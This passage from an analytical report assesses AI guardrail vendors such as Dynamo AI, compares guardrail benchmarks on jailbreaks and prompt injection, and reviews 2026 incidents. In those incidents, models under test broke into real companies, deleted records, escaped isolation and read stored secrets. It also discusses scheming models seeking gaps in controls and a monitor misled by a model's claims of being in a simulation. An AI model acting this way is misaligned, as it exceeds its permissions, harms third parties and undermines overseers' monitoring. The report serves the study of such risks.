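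By that standard, Dynamo AI's ready-made jailbreak filter has poor prospects as a separate product. AgentWarden's are better, though it competes with Microsoft's free toolkit and CrowdStrike for the same customers. Custom policies are probably Dynamo AI's safest product. A bank's rules on financial advice are specific to its products and regulators, so a general security vendor has less reason to build detectors for them. Dynamo AI can also work with models and security software from any supplier without favouring a parent company's products.

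Dynamo AI's main drawback is its small size. Care says investors are putting their money into fewer, larger rounds, and Dynamo AI has announced no round since 2023. A bank that signs with such a small company has to consider that the company might be sold, as Guardrails AI was, or run out of money. Running the software on the bank's own servers helps if the licence lets the bank keep using it. A detector for prompt injection would still go out of date quickly, because attackers adapt. A detector for a rule against social scoring would probably last longer, since most of the employees it checks are not trying to defeat it.

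## Does compliance tooling advance AI safety? The main views

Companies buy guardrails, tests and governance software to reduce enterprise risk. Many people who work on AI safety worry more about frontier AI risk, meaning large-scale harm caused by misuse of the most capable models or by the models' own harmful behavior. They disagree about whether products built to reduce enterprise risk also reduce frontier AI risk. People also disagree about whom safety is for, since a bank, a loan applicant and the general public may want different things from the same AI system.

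### Vendors: AI needs controls where companies use it

Christian Lau, Dynamo AI's co-founder and president, has put the vendors' case to Congress twice. In September 2025 he testified at a House subcommittee hearing on AI in finance and stated on the witness form that he was representing his company (Lau, 2025). According to Dynamo AI's summary of the testimony (Dynamo AI, 2025), the technology usually works, but for nearly every AI project that succeeds, another never reaches production because the institution can't manage the risk.

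Lau proposes using AI to control AI. No bank can hire enough people to foresee every attack, so models have to do much of the testing and checking, and people review the results. Dynamo AI says its guardrails check more than a million user interactions a day for security problems and breaches of bank policies.

In April 2026 Lau joined a House Homeland Security Committee roundtable on the risk that Anthropic's Mythos model poses to critical infrastructure. "AI security cannot stop at model safety," he said there. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can't know which databases a customer will connect to the model or which employees may see them. Controls therefore have to work at runtime, on the agent's real tools and permissions. Dynamo AI also quotes Lau as saying that the way forward is "not to slow innovation" but to invest in security and governance alongside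 it.

Lau's requests to Congress at the 2025 hearing included regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. He praised H.R. 4801, a bill that would create them for AI in finance, and pointed to Dynamo AI's part in sandbox programmes in Singapore. He also asked for government support for independent evaluators and guardrail providers, and warned that if many institutions depend on a single AI provider, its failure could affect them all. More evaluators, suppliers and AI projects would all be good for Dynamo AI's business, though they may also be good policy.

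The main weakness in Lau's case is that it explains why guardrails help companies deploy AI but offers much less evidence about whether those deployments are safe. Some projects stall in legal review for good reasons. Lau also works at a company that sells risk management, so he probably sees more projects that stalled over risk than projects that cost too much or didn't work.

Runtime controls also bind only the companies that install them. A power company can limit its own agents, but an attacker with a model as capable as Mythos will not put a guardrail on it. Dynamo AI partly accepts this in its account of the roundtable, where it also calls for investment in defensive and offensive cyber capabilities. The advice not to slow down therefore needs its own argument, because someone could agree with everything Lau says about runtime controls and still want developers to build the most capable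 models more slowly.

### Safety entrepreneurs: some products serve both purposes

*The case for AGI safety products*, by Marius Hobbhahn, defines these as products that are profitable and also meaningfully increase the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Hobbhahn has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by advanced AI models and now also builds tools for monitoring and controlling coding agents.

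His case depends on present work carrying over to future systems. He expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of today's, so tools for testing and monitoring will still be useful. He also thinks some commercial problems are similar enough to frontier safety problems for solutions to carry over. Companies want models that resist jailbreaks and don't leak secrets, while safety researchers need to know whether an AI system working inside a laboratory is scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers would reject. A well-calibrated monitor built to catch leaks could be adapted to look for scheming, and access controls that stop a dishonest employee would also restrict a misbehaving model.

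Hobbhahn notes that IT security is about 5–10% the size of the IT market, and thinks AI safety could become a similarly large business as AI takes over more of the economy. He expects it will be possible to spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027.

Other supporters of safety start-ups put more weight on what a business learns. A company finds out fairly quickly when nobody wants its product, whereas a researcher on a grant can spend years on a problem that matters only to other researchers. A company also sees how AI fails in real workplaces, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. These supporters compare AI to card payments, where the shop's payment processor, the card network and the bank can each catch fraud. A request to an AI system also passes through several companies' software, and each company can catch something the model's developer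 missed. Once a safety measure is on sale, a government can more easily require it.

Hobbhahn's examples include Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and Irregular and Gray Swan, which work on AI and computer security. None of the guardrail vendors compared earlier is on his list. The list does include the AI Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 standard that Credo AI has adopted, so the two industries are somewhat connected.

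Hobbhahn sets five conditions for an AGI safety product. The table applies them to two kinds of Dynamo AI product: a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from giving personal investment advice, and limits on the tools a coding agent can use. The verdicts are rough judgements and are not Hobbhahn's.

| Hobbhahn's condition | Investment-advice filter | Limits on an agent's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AGI safety work in particular | No | Perhaps, if others can use the methods |
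| Has a clear reason to help with AGI-level systems | Hardly | Yes, since access limits don't depend on a model's design |
| Makes deployment of frontier agents safer | No | Yes |
| Gets better for frontier safety as it gets better for customers | Rarely | Partly |
| Makes a profit | Unknown | Unknown |

The filter does badly because improving it mostly means learning more about what counts as investment advice, which is useful to the bank but has little to do with whether an advanced model is deceiving anyone. Tool limits do much better, because an agent with no means of sending data out can't easily leak it, whether it is following an attacker's hidden instruction or scheming on its own. But the attack that Dynamo AI has publicised, a poisoned customer ticket, comes from outside. A scheming model might know how the controls work and look for gaps in them, so good results against poisoned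 tickets would be only partial evidence that the limits would stop it.

Relying on customer feedback is a problem even for agent controls, because customers pay to fix the failures they notice. If a guardrail keeps blocking legitimate work, a bank will complain within days and the vendor will make it less strict. But it could take years for anyone to find out that a guardrail would miss a scheming model, because no customer has knowingly had one. Customer feedback is therefore weakest for the failures that matter most to frontier safety. A company that cares about those failures can still test for them, as Apollo does in its research, but it would be doing so because of its mission, with customers only providing the money.

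### Critics: the tooling mainly protects the buyer

Critics mostly address commercial safety work in general, but their case applies quite directly to guardrail vendors. A guardrail checks for what its buyer has specified. Lau treats this as a strength. He told Congress that financial institutions should be able to align AI with their own "definitions, policies, and risk tolerance", which includes deciding when to accept a risk. That is reasonable for risks that fall on the bank, but less so for risks that fall on other people. A chatbot can also follow all its owner's policies while the underlying model remains capable of helping somebody attack a hospital.

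Critics also worry that the tools speed up AI adoption and development. Models that make things up or obey strangers' instructions are hard to sell to banks, which slows their spread. People who think society needs more time to prepare will see some benefit in this delay. Vendors advertise that they remove the obstacle, and Dynamo AI says it helps organisations "accelerate secure AI adoption". More adoption means more revenue for the developers of the most capable models, who can spend it on building the next ones.

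Even the effect on ordinary incidents is uncertain. Suppose a guardrail prevents 80% of the incidents an AI system would otherwise cause. If a company responds by running five times as many systems of the same kind, the total number of incidents is the same as before the guardrail, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. The company benefits from using much more AI, but people outside it are no safer.

Critics' last complaint is that calling this work "safety" stretches the word. Stopping an airline's chatbot from quoting the wrong fare is good quality control, they argue, but no more a safety measure than correcting a printed price list. They call the looser usage "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. If legislators and investors count this work as AI safety, they may overestimate how much attention frontier risk is getting.

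Hobbhahn concedes much of this, even though he sells safety products. He writes that a company can get "pulled sideways" from the core problem towards short-term profit in many ways, and that many parts of safety research would gain nothing from having to make money.

In September 2026 several safety organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits of advanced models (ARI, 2026). Their demands concern the companies that develop these models, and the letter doesn't mention corporate guardrails. Lau also wants independent evaluation, but he asked Congress to encourage evaluators whom companies could choose to hire.

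Defenders of the tooling can answer that the buyer's interests and the public's often overlap. When a bank leaks a customer's file, the customer suffers too. The worry about speed applies only if companies without guardrails would wait to deploy AI. Many would probably deploy it anyway and accept the risk, in which case the guardrail is a clear gain. Developers of the most capable models also have far more people and money working on capabilities than any guardrail vendor does, so a vendor probably has little effect on the pace of progress. These replies do not address the complaint about the word "safety", but that complaint is about marketing rather than whether the filters are useful.

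### Consumer advocates: the law has to come first

Consumer advocates start with the interests of borrowers and depositors. They write about AI in banks rather than guardrail vendors, and they don't all agree.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, testified at the same hearing as Lau. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she argues that existing law forbids much of the harm that AI can do in finance, and that agencies need the money and independence to enforce it. She also argues that companies should have to tell consumers when an algorithm plays a part in a decision that could harm them, even if a person makes the final choice. She cites a student-loan company that paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general after its AI underwriting disproportionately penalised non-white and non-citizen applicants.

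That case shows a limit of guardrails that check one conversation at a time. Each refusal may look ordinary, and the discrimination appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions across groups of applicants. That comparison is a statistical audit, which is a different product from a filter.

Turner Lee and Lau also draw different conclusions from the difficulty of explaining AI models. PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking’s AI Promise and Pitfalls* reports that Lau said it is impossible to determine exactly why a generative model responded as it did, and that regulators might need to revise their guidance on managing risk. Turner Lee says lenders must be able to give accurate and specific reasons for turning somebody down, and can't use a model's complexity as an excuse. If both are right, a lender shouldn't let a generative model make the decision, even with guardrails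 on its output.

However, she told the subcommittee, "I am a fan of sandboxes," according to PYMNTS. She wants them to include disclosure, continuous monitoring and accountability. She is wary of waivers that let selected firms avoid the rules, citing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's conclusion that its own experiments had entrenched a single company's advantage.

Americans for Financial Reform (AFR), a campaign group, takes a harder line. Its article *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Cazarín, 2025), published a week after the hearing, called the proposed sandbox a "free pass" to experiment on customers and the financial system, and complained that the bill didn't acknowledge fair-lending law. Like Lau, Cazarín worries about the dominance of a few AI providers. An outage at one could disrupt many banks, and firms using similar models might all buy or sell at once. Lau proposes a greater variety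 of suppliers, while Cazarín wants regulators to keep supervising.

Both opposition to the bill and support for it grew. NCLC's *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination* (2025) announced a letter from 64 groups opposing H.R. 4801 by name. According to Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joined by 89 Groups to Oppose Financial AI Sandbox Giveaway* (2026), a larger coalition wrote to oppose financial AI sandboxes in May 2026. The House Financial Services Committee still advanced the bill that month. Mass Insider (2026) describes the bill's aim as letting financial institutions test AI without immediate fear of enforcement. U.S. Congress' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), the version that reached the full House in June, had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

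A similar proposal, for "AI Innovation Labs", appeared in the CLARITY Act, a Senate bill on cryptocurrency. The 78 groups that signed Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026) accepted that AI in finance could benefit consumers. They wanted companies to keep developing and using AI under the existing rules, without exemptions, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The bill failed in the Senate on 15 September, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Because the bill was mainly about cryptocurrency, the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of the labs.

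The most concrete objections come from a letter that Common Cause and others (2026) sent the day before the vote. They write that under the draft, a firm could win protection from enforcement even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully refused mortgages to Black applicants. Reports to Congress could not name the firms taking part, so outsiders would struggle to find such cases. These are strong points. Common Cause and others also argue that because models have recently escaped from their test environments, nobody can safely test AI while regulations are suspended. This argument is weaker because it confuses two kinds of sandbox. A computer sandbox is meant to contain a program, while a regulatory sandbox relaxes rules for a company, so a failure of one doesn't tell us much about the other.

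The best reply to the consumer advocates is that legal enforcement usually comes after people have been hurt, and somebody still has to notice a violation among millions of interactions. Turner Lee's own advice on AI agents includes continuous monitoring and limits on what the agents can do, which is roughly what AgentWarden and its competitors offer. Regulators may also leave gaps. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies spent the year putting agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. A bank that uses agents in the meantime needs some controls.

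But this is a reason to have both the law and the tools. Strict rules create customers for compliance software, as the AI Act did for Dynamo AI's Article 5 guardrails, so it isn't obvious that relaxing them, even temporarily, would help Lau's company, though he is enthusiastic about the idea. It may help if a sandbox gets more AI projects started and regulators expect each one to have guardrails.

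### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much weight to give a bank's freedom to set its own risk tolerance. But much of it turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- **What would companies do without guardrails?** If they would hold AI back, the critics are right that the tools speed up deployment, and the case for them depends on how much harm they prevent. If companies would deploy it anyway, the tools probably reduce harm.
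- **How many attacks do guardrails stop when the attacker adapts, and at what false positive rate?** The vendors' case needs a good answer here. A guardrail that fails against determined attackers could make things worse by giving its buyer false confidence.
- **Do tools built for ordinary companies help with the most capable models?** Hobbhahn's argument needs them to. It would count in his favour if frontier developers used such tools, or if monitors designed for leaks and jailbreaks also caught misconduct by the models themselves.
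- **Do customers of the companies that buy these tools suffer less harm, or do the companies just have better records?** Comparing lending outcomes and complaints at similar banks with and without the tools would help to answer this. Results from past sandboxes would show whether regulators can relax the rules for a trial without borrowers paying for it.

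## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

### Do guardrails detect what vendors sell them to detect?

Independent tests of guardrails are rare, and the two most useful ones did not include Dynamo AI's products. Researchers at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French research centre that sells no guardrails, contributed to both.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built a benchmark called BELLS and used it in January and February 2025 to test five specialised products: Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit. The test set had 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 prompts that disguised a request. The researchers also gave the prompts to general-purpose models, with a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign.

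The BELLS score gives half its weight to detection and half to avoiding false alarms:

$$\text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{disguised}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - F)$$

The two $D$ terms are the shares of plain and disguised harmful prompts that the system detects, and $F$ is its false positive rate. A filter that flags either nothing or everything scores 0.5, so the useful range is 0.5 to 1.

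| System | Type | BELLS score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General-purpose | 0.926 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose | 0.890 | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 0.820 | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 0.810 | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.700 | 0.0% |
| LangKit | Specialised | 0.665 | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 0.646 | 0.6% |

All six general-purpose models in the ranking beat all five products. LLM Guard did especially badly on plain requests, catching about two of roughly 330 openly harmful ones. This is partly because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were tested as jailbreak detectors, and a plain request for help with a crime is not a jailbreak. The researchers argue that a real filter has to handle both. GPT-4 had a small advantage because it helped label the prompts.

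General-purpose models often answered requests they had classed as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. This result is better for the vendors because it supports Lau's argument that a separate check is useful, although in this test the check didn't require a specialised product.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera Guard and LLM Guard, in the successor benchmark, *BELLS-O*. They measured speed and cost as well as accuracy. They could not access two other commercial guardrails, which they don't name.

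| Task | System | Type | Detected | False positive rate | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
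| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

The best specialised detectors now match general-purpose models at catching plainly harmful requests, and specialised detectors as a group are about five times faster. General-purpose models are still better overall at catching jailbreaks. LLM Guard caught about 63% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about half of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak test.

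The jailbreak false positive rates overstate the problem, because the harmless prompts in that test were written in the form of a jailbreak, and a bank might be happy to block those. Lakera Guard's 20.3% false positive rate on ordinary harmless requests is more worrying, although it comes from the product's default policy and a customer might do better with other settings.

The specialists did better on prompt injection, perhaps partly because the researchers asked the general-purpose models whether a prompt was harmful, and an injected instruction can look harmless. Asking them about injection might have narrowed the gap.

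Cost also favours small detectors when traffic is heavy. At the prices and prompt lengths in BELLS-O, checking a million outputs would cost about $950 with GPT-5.2, compared with about $86 with Qwen3Guard if it handled them one at a time, or $11 in large batches. A big bank could afford any of these, but the difference would matter to a vendor with 40 staff.

BELLS-O supports Dynamo AI's choice to build small detectors only indirectly, because it covers standard categories such as cyberattacks and self-harm, not rules that customers write themselves. It also leaves out long conversations, agents' tool calls and real customer traffic.

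The best evidence on enforcing customers' own rules comes from *DynaGuard*, by Monte Hoover, Tom Goldstein and colleagues. They wrote 543 test conversations, each with a policy to enforce. The policies had a median of 10 rules and a maximum of 91. A rule might forbid discounts, for example, or allow returns only within 60 days.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 13.1 out of 100, WildGuard 20.9 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard 23.7, although all three did well on standard safety tests. The general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1, and the largest DynaGuard model scored 73.1. These results suggest that detectors trained on fixed categories work poorly on a company's own rules, and that training on varied policies helps a lot. But DynaGuard's score is still modest, and its developers designed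 the test.

*DynaGuard* cites but does not test Guardformer, a small guardrail model that Dynamo AI's Vaikkunth Mugunthan and Eric Lin helped develop. Without an independent test, a buyer has to rely on Dynamo AI's own figures or run a trial on its own conversations. A trial would probably be more informative than any public benchmark because it would test the model on the rules the buyer is paying to enforce.

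### Why small error rates matter at scale

Dynamo AI reports daily traffic of roughly a million interactions. Suppose that 0.1% of them break a policy, and that a guardrail catches 95% of those violations with a false positive rate of 1%. These rates are illustrative and are not measurements of Dynamo AI's products.

| | Breaks policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
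| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, about 9%, are correct. Acceptable interactions outnumber violations 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the alerts.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would barely improve the share of alerts that are correct, which would still be only 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. Lin's results for DynamoGuard do not include the false positive rate.

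Public tests are too small to settle the matter. The main BELLS-O test used 300 harmless requests, and Waibl and colleagues note that a detector that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag up to 1.3% of harmless requests in wider use. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce 13,000 false alarms.

Spending two minutes on each false alarm in the example would take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 40 people. Dynamo AI's traffic, and therefore the review work, is presumably spread over many customers. A customer that can't review the alerts has to either block messages automatically, which annoys legitimate users, or loosen the filter, which lets more violations through.

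A company could reduce false alarms by sending only the flagged messages to a slower general-purpose model. Checking 10,940 messages this way would cost roughly $10 a day. If the second model confirmed 95% of the real violations and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, about 900 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones would remain. The two kinds of detector therefore compete less than the benchmarks suggest. The second check would help less if both made mistakes on the same messages.

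A company can probably accept 50 missed violations a day if they are off-topic answers. But a single missed attack could empty a customer database, and an attacker who fails can try again. Filters are best suited to frequent, minor failures, and a company needs firmer limits for rare, serious ones.

### Could controls at a customer's site have stopped the incidents of 2026?

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. These cases are the best available evidence on whether controls like Dynamo AI's AgentWarden would help with frontier AI risk.

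In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four of its own incidents. Each began as a hacking exercise in which a Claude model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, which is on Hobbhahn's list of safety companies.

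The table also includes two incidents outside that assessment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case involving Claude Mythos 5.

| Incident | How the model reached outside systems | Would blocking internet access have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
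| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, copied user data and deleted records | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| An internal Anthropic model broke into an unrelated company's systems | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained control of a third party's machine | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Agents broke out of an isolated test environment | Testers had tried this, and it failed |
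| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the UK institute's test | Testers provided access deliberately | Yes, but the testers wanted it online |

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, which supports the principle behind AgentWarden's limits on tools. However, the relevant control was an ordinary network block. Sorting tools by capability is of little use here because a hacking test typically gives an agent a command line, and that one tool can read files, take in outside content and send data out.

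The network block was also supposed to be in place already. A customer can misconfigure a purchased product as easily as Anthropic and Irregular misconfigured that block. A second, separately managed control would still have helped, because both controls would have had to fail.

The OpenAI case is more worrying for anyone relying on such limits. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. A list of permitted tools does not restrain an agent that can compromise the machine that enforces it. Guardrails are software too, so a capable agent might attack them the same way.

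Checking individual actions worked better than might have been expected. Anthropic had switched off its safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do. When it replayed its three main incidents with those safeguards, it found that the misuse filters from its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the filter that stops dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic's new live monitors also detected the behaviour reliably.

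Filters that Anthropic had built for ordinary customers would have stopped harmful actions that no user had asked for, which supports Hobbhahn's position. The evidence is limited because Anthropic was testing its own filters on incidents it already knew about. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. A company that uses an AI model to judge an agent's actions should probably give little weight to the agent's explanations.

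Written rules helped with one model. When Anthropic replayed moments from the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. But stronger hints that its target was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Instructions are therefore useful, but a company can't rely on them alone.

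All six incidents took place in tests by AI developers, their partners or a government institute. None began at a bank or another customer of the guardrail vendors, and there is no public sign that Dynamo AI's products run inside the laboratories. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Anthropic found its cases by searching its own transcripts, eventually some 481 million of them. Few customers are likely to have searched as thoroughly, so the lack of reports from them is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

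The victims were more like the vendors' customers, but guardrails would have done little to protect them because the attacks came from someone else's AI. In the first three cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the attacks. Better passwords and ordinary intrusion detection would have protected the victims more than any product compared here.

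### Whose safety does the money buy?

Regulation can make a company pay for other people's safety. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects people from social scoring, and the possible fines give a bank a strong reason to buy a guardrail, even though the people protected are not Dynamo AI's customers. The critics' complaint that a guardrail checks only what its buyer wants is therefore weaker where the law requires the buyer to protect others.

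The Act's rules for high-risk uses matter more to banks, because those uses include assessing whether a person is creditworthy. A bank that uses AI for this will have to monitor the system, keep its logs and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Some demand for compliance software will presumably be delayed too, even though the risk to borrowers stays the same.

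Logs and monitoring help borrowers only if somebody uses them to find and correct bad decisions. There seems to be no public study of whether borrowers do better at banks that have these tools, so it is easier to show that paying for them gives a bank evidence of compliance than that it leads to better treatment for customers.

The Act handles frontier AI risk separately and puts the main duties on developers of the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for those developers names four large-scale risks. BELLS-O tests detectors on three of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It omits the fourth, loss of control over AI, which Waibl and colleagues consider inapplicable to tests of this kind of filter. Guardrails are therefore somewhat relevant to the misuse of powerful models, but a bank has little legal reason to buy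 them for that purpose, and they largely don't address loss of control.

AI developers' own choices of assessor are also informative. In November 2026 OpenAI embedded four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), but not Dynamo AI or any of the five rivals compared earlier.

These assessors do different work from a guardrail vendor. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups examine how long the model could work unaided, whether it would scheme or undermine oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6, including pre-release versions, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

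They also get access that a vendor normally lacks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. A bank buying a model through an ordinary commercial service would not usually see any of this. METR was also assessing the whole company, whereas DynamoEval tests a single system.

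OpenAI's choices suggest that it treats enterprise risk and frontier AI risk as separate problems that need different suppliers. They don't show that it thinks guardrails are worthless, since an assessor and a filter do different jobs and OpenAI bought Promptfoo for its business platform.

The separation isn't complete. Apollo Research started with research on deceptive models and later added tools for coding agents. There is much less evidence of a company moving the other way, from compliance software to work on the risks that worry frontier developers.
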